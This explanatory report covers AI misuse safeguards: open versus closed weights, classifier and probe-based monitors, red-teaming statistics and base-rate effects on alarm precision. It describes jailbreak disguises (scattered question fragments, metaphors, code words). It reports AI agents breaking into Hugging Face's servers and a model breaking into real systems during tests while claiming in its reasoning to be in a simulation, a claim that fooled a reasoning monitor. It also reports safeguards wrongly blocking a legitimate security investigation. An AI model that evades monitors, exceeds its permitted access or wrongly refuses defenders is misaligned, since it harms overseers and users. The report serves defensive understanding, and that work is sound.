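# Predicting and Blocking AI-Assisted Attacks, and the Misuse of Model Copies Outside Their Developer's Control

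## What is the dual-use problem, and what does leaving the developer's control mean?

A capability is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Artificial intelligence models that can analyse software or reason about biology, for example, are useful to people who protect computers and public health, and also to people who want to do damage. Developers try to prevent misuse by monitoring how customers use their models and blocking requests that look like part of an attack. These measures depend on the developer running the model, so they stop working when someone else obtains a copy and runs it elsewhere, whether the developer published the model, an insider leaked it or a thief stole it.

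### One request, two purposes

In spring 2026 the American AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let attackers into systems. It found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model also built an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. With that exploit, a criminal could have forged security certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to every visitor, but a patch now exists.

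The repair began with finding the flaw, as the fraud would have. A defender and an attacker do the same work until they find a flaw, and could type the same request. The finding stays useful to an attacker until users have installed a patch. By 22 May 2026, software maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though the usual 90-day period for repairs had mostly not yet passed.

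A developer can therefore learn little about a user's intent from the wording of a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That customer may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it. Much of the work that security professionals do could serve either purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences) and malware analysis among the defensive techniques that can also cause harm. The same problem arises in biology. Anthropic tested how well a later model, Claude Mythos 5, could predict the effect of genetic changes on the outer shell of a small virus used to deliver gene therapies. This skill would help a drug designer, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

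Even people who examine the same exchange can disagree about it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the alleged jailbreak as essentially a request to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders make every day. This is one party's account, and the government's letter gave no details. If the account is right, officials and the developer disagreed about whether the same request was an attack technique or routine maintenance.

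Safeguards that block legitimate work also do harm. When AI agents (models that act through software tools) from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading commercial models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, those models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face switched to models without that restriction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a policy dilemma because safeguards that refuse too much hamper defenders.

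### Weights, and where the safeguards sit

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. As Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a computer processes the user's text with the first layer of weights, processes the result with the next layer, and continues until it produces an output. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them little by little until the outputs improve. The first and longest stage uses an enormous collection of text. The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the raw model further on a small amount of new data to turn it into a usable product.

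The initial training of a leading model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning costs comparatively little. Anyone who obtains the finished weights therefore avoids the initial training cost and can afford to alter the model. Running the largest models still takes specialised hardware, so not everyone who has the weights can use them.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to a service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models. "Open source" usually means that the training code and data are available too. Bengio and colleagues order the release options by how open they are. In the closed options, a developer may offer a chat application, a programming interface or even a fine-tuning service while keeping the weights. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity,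 told CBS News that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control every interaction with the helper while others let the customer take it home.

An unsupervised copy is a model copy running where its developer can neither observe nor stop it. The term covers copies of both published and stolen models, because they raise the same problem.

A developer can build safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also run separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. These programs are often classifiers, which score how likely a text or an action is to be harmful.

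Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, show how much can depend on the programs around a model. Anthropic runs safeguards around Fable 5 that hand riskier requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It lifts some of those safeguards for a small group of defenders and calls that product Mythos 5. In the company's own tests, which included no attempts at evasion, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic described Mythos 5 at launch as the strongest model in the world in cybersecurity. Because this difference comes from the surrounding system and not the weights, a thief who copied the weights would get the model without the classifiers.

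A copy of the model would keep the refusals trained into it, but they are not a firm barrier, because Rescorla judges that further training can reverse them in current models with only a small loss of ability.

### What a developer can do while it hosts the model

Everyone who uses a hosted model goes through its host, which can monitor use, refuse requests, ban users, and update or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests that may each look harmless.

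Refusals can vary by user. OpenAI vets security professionals and then has its classifiers refuse them less often, and Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follows the same principle. Such schemes partly get round the dual-use problem, because a user's identity may give some indication of their purpose when the request does not. If a user turns out to be dangerous, the host can close the account. In 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts of people it found using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it also reported them. CBS News credits the discovery partly to Claude being a closed model.

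The June order shows the last two powers at work. It applied to foreign nationals and took effect at once. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with new safeguards. The Free Press Journal reported that government researchers had tested them. The model was available first on Anthropic's own services, and access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow. Users did not have to install the new safeguards, because a host can change the system on its own side.

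A developer has none of these powers over an unsupervised copy. Staff at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, and at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It states that once the weights are out, a developer cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an instance of misuse to its source. Whoever runs the copy can leave out the filters, and the developer has no account to close. The developer may publish a safer version, but the old one keeps working, and an attacker has good reason to keep it.

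Some weaker forms of influence remain. A company that runs an open-weight model for its own customers can monitor its use, but the company decides whether to do so, no longer the developer. Websites that distribute models can take one down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant obstacle for casual users but a poor one against motivated people who can find another copy. Developers can also study modified versions that others post publicly, or look for patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models.

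Hosting does not give complete control either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress in a brief trial towards a jailbreak that would work broadly against Fable 5, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. Hosts also see only part of what their customers do with the answers. The main advantage of hosting is that after a block fails, the host may still notice the attack, close the account and repair the safeguard for everyone. The developer can do none of this once someone has removed the refusals from a copy outside its control.

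### Release runs one way

A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but it cannot reverse an open release. Tse and colleagues therefore call open release "one-directional" and treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk.

Publishing a dangerous model is a harder mistake to correct than withholding a harmless one, because the developer cannot take the weights back. A developer that withheld a harmless model can still publish the weights later, though people will have missed its benefits in the meantime. The risk from a published model may also grow after release, because the model stays fixed while methods of attack improve. Rescorla points out that people may later strip the safeguards from a model that seemed safe when it came out.

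A developer can respond by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, and until it published them, it could still have stopped the release.

The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights matters in proportion to what the model can do, so it is not by itself a case against openness. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Researchers need weights to study how models work. Open weights also let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt a model to their language when its developer never would have. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia,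 argued in a letter of July 2026 that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Defenders can also be harmed when a developer withdraws a model. Those who relied on Fable 5 lost access to it for almost three weeks in June, which could not have happened to anyone with their own copy.

### Four measures of error

A monitor is a system that reads what users and models do and flags suspected misuse. It works from incomplete evidence, so it will make mistakes, and four measures describe them. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 requests reach a monitor and 100 of them belong to real attacks.

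| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all requests that are real attacks, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 135, or about 67%. Precision depends on both the monitor and the base rate, so when attacks are rare, a much larger share of the same monitor's flags are false alarms.

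Published figures often measure something other than the false-positive rate. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is the share of all traffic that the classifiers flag, whether correctly or mistakenly. The equivalent in the table is 135 of 1,000.

The scan of open-source software gives a real example of precision, though for flaws rather than attackers. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious and confirmed 1,587 as genuine. Precision was therefore 90.6% if any genuine flaw counts as correct, but only 62.4% if the flaw must also be as serious as the model claimed. Recall is harder to calculate because Anthropic would need to know how many flaws the model missed, and nobody has a complete list of the flaws in that software. A host likewise doesn't know how many attackers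 its monitor never flagged.

### Predicting, blocking and detecting

Predicting an attack, blocking it and detecting it afterwards require different evidence, though discussions of AI misuse often confuse them. Predicting an attack means judging, before the harm occurs, that a request or series of requests is probably part of one. Blocking means intervening, for example by refusing to answer or cutting off an account. Detecting an attack afterwards means recognising from records that it took place.

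Prediction, blocking and later detection can each occur without the others. A host may predict an attack and send the case to a human reviewer without stopping anything. It may also block requests without predicting anything about the user. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions on biology and chemistry to the weaker model, whatever their apparent purpose, because Anthropic preferred a broad rule to a delay. Later detection cannot undo the harm, but it lets the host ban the people responsible and prepare for the next attempt. A high block rate in a test is therefore poor evidence that a host can tell attackers from defenders, and a report of banned accounts does not show that the host stopped their users in time.

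All three acts require someone who can see the requests or the records, which connects the two questions in the title. The first is how well a host can recognise an attack before it succeeds, and when that judgement is good enough to act on. The second is what people can do with copies that no host oversees. Monitoring protects only where someone runs it, so its value depends partly on how far the best unsupervised copies lag behind the best hosted models. Rescorla expects that good safeguards on hosted models will, at most, push well-funded attackers towards open-weight ones, where they must supply their own computers and accept slightly weaker results. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that holds for the skills an attacker needs, a host that blocks a new kind of help today gives defenders some months to prepare.

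## How does a system that predicts and blocks misuse work?

The developer of a hosted model can check for misuse at several points. The model may refuse a request. If it starts to answer, a fast program scores the exchange, and a slower but more accurate one examines anything suspicious and can stop the answer. Over time, the developer can also review what an account has done, and restrict or close it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence in depth, because one layer may stop an attack that another missed.

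The benefit of using several layers depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, as many as one in ten could get through. Developers therefore look for layers that make different mistakes.

### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, to decline dangerous requests, such as for help with growing a dangerous virus. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model responded safely to 99.8% of test prompts about severe biological misuse, up from 94.3% for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 2.2% of the harmless biology prompts, compared with 1.1% for Sol. OpenAI trains these refusals separately from the classifiers around the model,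 so that a jailbreak that defeats the refusals is less likely to defeat the classifiers too.

The programs around the model form a two-tier monitor. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that check only whether each conversation contains content about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, and let everything else through. The virus request goes on to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI has trained to reason about its safety policy. This model assigns the answer to a threat category, if one applies, and blocks high-risk answers. It also blocks some help that Astra itself might give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, although OpenAI can relax that restriction for vetted organisations.

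For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether the answer is harmful. The system then either shows the user the rest of the answer or blocks it.

Besides blocking answers, OpenAI may review an account more deeply when its activity passes a risk threshold, first by automated means and in some cases by hand. The company may then monitor the account more closely, tighten its blocks, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend the account. It can also switch Astra to a stricter setting that makes the model refuse most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it normally allows. A business that passes on requests from many customers can attach a customer identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI act against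 one person without cutting off the rest. A developer may also report someone, as Anthropic has done.

Vetted users get much more help. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is usable. Under Daybreak Blue, a configuration for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Defenders without vetted access therefore get almost no help with these tasks.

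Security engineers have long used similar systems, called intrusion prevention systems, to protect computer networks. These inspect traffic on its way to a machine and block whatever looks like an attack. They may compare the traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, or look for departures from the network's usual behaviour. Signatures cause few false alarms but miss new attacks. Behavioural detection can detect new attacks, but it also flags unusual traffic that is harmless.

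AI developers use versions of both methods. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks it already knows, and reviews accounts for patterns of escalation. A trained classifier falls in between, because it learns from examples but can recognise a harmful request nobody has made before. Its task is harder than a network filter's, because a malicious request to a model may have the same form as an ordinary one, whereas malicious network traffic often differs in form from ordinary traffic.

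### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers and how well they withstand attack. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what a model may and may not help with, and trains the classifiers on those conversations.

The company's older system had one classifier that checked only the user's input and another that checked only the model's output. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, exploited this separation. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful question through harmless-looking material and had the model put them together. Others got the model to answer in metaphors or call chemicals by innocent names, so the answer looked harmless when checked without the question.

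Such disguises also make the model's answers worse, so an attacker who gets through this way has a weaker assistant. Anthropic tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two disguised scores still worried the researchers, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

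The remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It scores the question first, then keeps scoring every few tokens (words or parts of words) as the model writes, with the whole conversation available. A question split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it, and code words are easier to recognise next to the instructions that introduced them.

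In tests, red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query in the exchange classifier as in the older system. Some of this gain may come from model size rather than added context, because the exchange classifier was larger and more capable than the output classifier it replaced. It also used 50% more computing.

### Reading the model's own activations

Anthropic first tried to reduce the compute required by running two classifiers in sequence. A light classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a stronger one. This cascade used much less compute than the older system, though part of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering. The light classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it processed every exchange.

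The next step was to replace the light classifier with something almost free. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. The score z is on a log-odds scale, so zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful and a higher score means harm is more likely. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

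The probe has to give a score after every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one might then turn to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout that shared paragraph.

Anthropic therefore weights the error at each point in the text by the exponential of the probe's score there. Low-scoring points add almost nothing to the total error, so the probe can treat the harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. Anthropic also averages the score over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

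In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed when it had access to all the layers. That nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, when both were set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test also used recorded attacks, which cannot adapt to a new defence as a live attacker would.

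The probe and the separate classifier also disagreed more than two separate classifiers did, and together they stopped more attacks than either alone. A likely reason is that the probe uses information from inside the protected model, which a separate classifier does not receive.

### The cascade and its score

In the final system the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

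final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose, for example, that the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −2. The final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, which still indicates harm. If the classifier instead gives it −4, a stronger indication that the exchange is harmless, the final score falls to −0.15. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's, but only when it is far enough below zero.

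Escalation only triggers a second check, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms at that stage. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the company ran the system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real conversations without controlling the answers. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 (5.5%), and the whole system would have refused about 50 (0.05%). How many of those 50 were real attacks depends on how common attacks are in the traffic.

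In this design, exchanges that the probe scores below the threshold never reach the classifier, so an attack that evades the probe gets through however good the classifier is. To get past OpenAI's topic filter, an attacker would have to disguise the subject and not just the harmful purpose, but the filter also sends ordinary biology conversations to the more compute-intensive second tier.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 for the original Constitutional Classifiers. That comparison overstates the improvement, because Anthropic's later implementation of the older system refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The two intermediate versions refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the final one. The probe helped most clearly by reducing computation, and the final system needs 3.5% as much as the older one.

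### What the red-teaming can and cannot establish

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past the classifiers. Each participant tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced useful answers to more than five of the eight. An answer was useful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions without being redesigned for each, so they looked for attacks that answered all eight. OpenAI similarly worries less about a single harmful answer, because someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with many steps.

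The table shows the results Cunningham and colleagues report for the four systems. The last column, calculated from the counts alone, gives the range of underlying rates that fit each count at the 95% level if successes are independent rare events (an exact Poisson interval).

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
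| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. The final system's measured rate is nearly four times lower than the older system's, but its single success is also compatible with a true rate above the older system's measured 0.019. A direct comparison is fairer, because intervals can overlap even when one system is stronger. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, the newest would still do at least this well about 15% of the time, so the results favour the newest system but are not conclusive.

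In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, nobody in the programme found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Four attacks on the older system had done so, but the final system received fewer queries. At the older system's rate, that many queries would have produced about 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about a third of the time.

These calculations understate the uncertainty because many queries come from the same people pursuing the same idea, so they are not independent. Anthropic also changed the test for the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, revising the rewards and giving participants practice questions with marking schemes. Participants could evidently continue after many refusals, since the count includes only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A real attacker who triggers that many flags risks losing the account,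 although he may be able to open another.

A reward programme can miss attacks that specialists find. Participants found no attack that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of programme, so it is weak evidence about what such experts could do. The researchers also learned that ordinary software bugs can let attacks through by keeping the classifier from seeing the conversation, however accurate the classifier is.

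### Tests by outside specialists

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every model it had tried, including leading ones. The safeguards had still improved a good deal. The team broke one model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but took more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

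Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment by companies, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Some companies' newest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took about five hours. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute drew a similar conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

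In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team shares its findings with the companies. Six hours is a rough measure of the strength of the chatbot's safeguards, since it also depends on the team's skill and on attacks it has built up over years. Still, it shows that a block that stops most people may delay a specialist by less than a working day.

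OpenAI reports better results for Astra, which came out later. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock prohibited help without badly weakening the model, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. The firms had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they could see which layer had blocked them. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added countermeasures. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

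The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's biological safeguards on prepared requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse (roughly its recall) and 4.7% of the harmless ones (roughly its false-positive rate). The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 1%, so Astra had higher recall but more false alarms. SecureBio assessed Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. If the 66.2% comes from that assessment, the lack of filters explains part of the difference.

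Recall on a prepared test depends heavily on which cases the test's makers pick. OpenAI builds its test set for the monitor from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations its investigators want the monitor to catch, and artificial examples of misuse the company has not yet seen.

### Which harms the classifiers cover

The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in this area in 2025 because, after testing new models, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's two-tier monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic has also added cybersecurity classifiers to Fable 5.

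Protection against other kinds of misuse is much weaker. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful content from the same model. A developer can therefore truthfully describe a model as hard to jailbreak for help with weapons even when users post examples of abusive output within hours of its release. Results for one kind of harm are weak evidence of how well a model is protected against others, such as fraud or harassment, for which the developer may not have built a dedicated classifier.

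Even in the fields they cover, the classifiers do not block everything. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI at one point sorted biology content into three categories. The system blocked direct requests for help with biological weapons, usually gave only general answers where information had both dangerous and scientific uses, and shared basic explanations freely. The middle category is the hardest to police because a patient attacker may get something useful from a series of answers that are each acceptable.

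Agents are also harder to stop in time. A classifier can hold back a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it, but an agent may already have acted by the time a monitor detects what it is doing. OpenAI runs a separate monitor alongside its agents to check whether they go beyond their user's instructions. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before it does.

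## What does an alarm mean when real attacks are rare?

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags. If it checks a million harmless exchanges for every real attack, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms per attack. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the monitor's accuracy and ignore how rare attacks are.

### From error rates to precision

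Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, connects the chance that an attack raises a flag with the chance that a flag points to an attack:

P(attack | flag) = P(flag | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(flag)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is precision, P(flag | attack) is recall and P(attack) is the base rate. Flags come from both attacks and harmless exchanges, so P(flag) is the sum of two parts:

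precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are real attacks. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. On an average day it flags 9.5 attacks and about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so its precision is 9.5 ÷ 5,009.5, or 0.19%, which means about one flag in 527 is correct.

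The flag is still strong evidence. This monitor is 1,900 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless exchange (95% ÷ 0.05%), so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,900. But because the odds were only about one to a million before the flag, they are still only about one to 526 after it.

Better recall would barely improve precision. Catching every attack would raise it from 0.19% to 0.20%, while halving the false-positive rate would double it to 0.38%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

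In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise two true alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of 66%. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce precision only to 58%. But raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and reduce precision to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than missed attacks do.

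Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to Axelsson that most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, although nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. An operator who ignores alarms misses the true ones too. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for his scenario. A few came close to what he required, so he did not claim the task was impossible.

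### Why ordinary tests hide the problem

Researchers usually test detectors on datasets that contain many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents, such as an agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

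Abbasi and colleagues then calculated how their detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions. One detector, which ranked attacks above harmless sessions fairly well, had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. With the same error rates and one hijacked session in 1,000, precision would be about 0.4%. Precision at the 2% attack rate also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when the researchers changed only the share of harmless sessions that closely resembled attacks. These sessions were synthetic, so the figures for a real service could differ, but a host would need to know its own mix of harmless users as well as its attack rate to estimate precision.

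A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test appears to have 100% precision at any base rate. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, avoids this problem by calculating precision from the highest false-positive rate compatible with the test results. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless cases, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, or 30,000 false alarms a day in the invented service. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million harmless cases without a false alarm.

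### A second check

The usual remedy is to check each alarm again. Suppose a second check on the invented service keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 8.6 true alarms and 50 false ones remain each day, so precision rises from 0.19% to about 15%, while recall falls only from 95% to 85.5%.

That calculation assumes that the second check wrongly confirms only 1% of the first check's false alarms. But a developer may have measured that 1% on ordinary traffic, which is much easier to classify. The 5,000 exchanges that reach the second check include the requests from virologists and security engineers that most resemble attacks, and the second check may make the same mistakes as the first. If it wrongly confirms 20% of the 5,000, 1,000 false alarms remain and precision is only about 0.8%.

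Two checks are more likely to make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was working in a simulation. Anthropic then tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident, because it also treated this false claim as true. A second check therefore adds most when it uses different information. For example, a probe that reads the model's activations can supplement a classifier that reads the text.

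Repeated checks can work at a very large scale when a false alarm harms nobody. In the same investigation, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of tests and training. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is some evidence of good recall, but the scan may still have missed others.

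### What a flag rate leaves out

A published flag rate counts correct and mistaken flags alike, so it gives precision only when combined with two other quantities:

precision = recall × base rate ÷ flag rate

The hypothetical monitor flags about 0.05% of exchanges. With 10 attacks a day, its precision cannot exceed 0.2%, even if it catches every attack. With 5,000 attacks a day and the same flag rate, every flag could be correct. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic is therefore compatible with very low or very high precision.

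A host could estimate precision by asking reviewers to judge a random sample of flags. In a sample of 1,000 flags from the invented service, about two would be correct. If the reviewers mistook 1% of the harmless cases for attacks, they would wrongly confirm about 10 flags and overestimate precision about sixfold.

### When is a weak alarm enough to act on?

Low precision does not by itself make an alarm useless, because the right response also depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a flagged exchange is an attack. Acting against a harmless user costs C_false, and failing to act against an attacker costs C_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is better when the second amount is larger, which happens when

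p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The table applies this rule to three actions. The harm figures are invented, and one unit is the harm done by wrongly withholding a single answer.

| Action | C_false | C_miss | Act if p exceeds | After one flag (0.19%) | After the second check (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold one answer | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | Act | Act |
| Suspend the account | 500 | 10,000 | 4.8% | Wait | Act |
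| Report the person to the police | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | Wait | Wait |

A weak alarm can justify withholding an answer but not reporting the person who asked. A harmless user who is refused an answer can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but one who is reported may face a police investigation.

The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If withholding the answer has already stopped the attack, a report can prevent only what the person might try next. This makes C_miss smaller for the report, so the threshold for reporting is higher.

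The result is also very sensitive to C_miss, which nobody can measure well for a catastrophe. Setting it at 100 million units would lower the reporting threshold to 0.01%, and the invented host would report nearly every exchange it flagged, about 5,000 a day. The police could not investigate that many reports, so most of them would prevent nothing. A large possible harm is a reason to act on weak evidence only if the action would reduce that harm.

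According to Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, Google tuned Gmail's filter so that only 0.05% of good emails went to the spam folder, and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox, because users mind losing an important message more than deleting an unwanted one. In account recovery, the system should refuse doubtful requests, because letting in a hijacker does more damage than turning away the owner. Bursztein also recommends human review and a way to appeal, both of which reduce the harm from false alarms.

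In biology, Anthropic puts great weight on not missing attacks. In May 2026 one of its classifiers flagged a request to write a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that such work can look much like vaccine research, and that the company chose to be overly cautious because of the possible consequences.

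### Do rare attacks make prediction useless?

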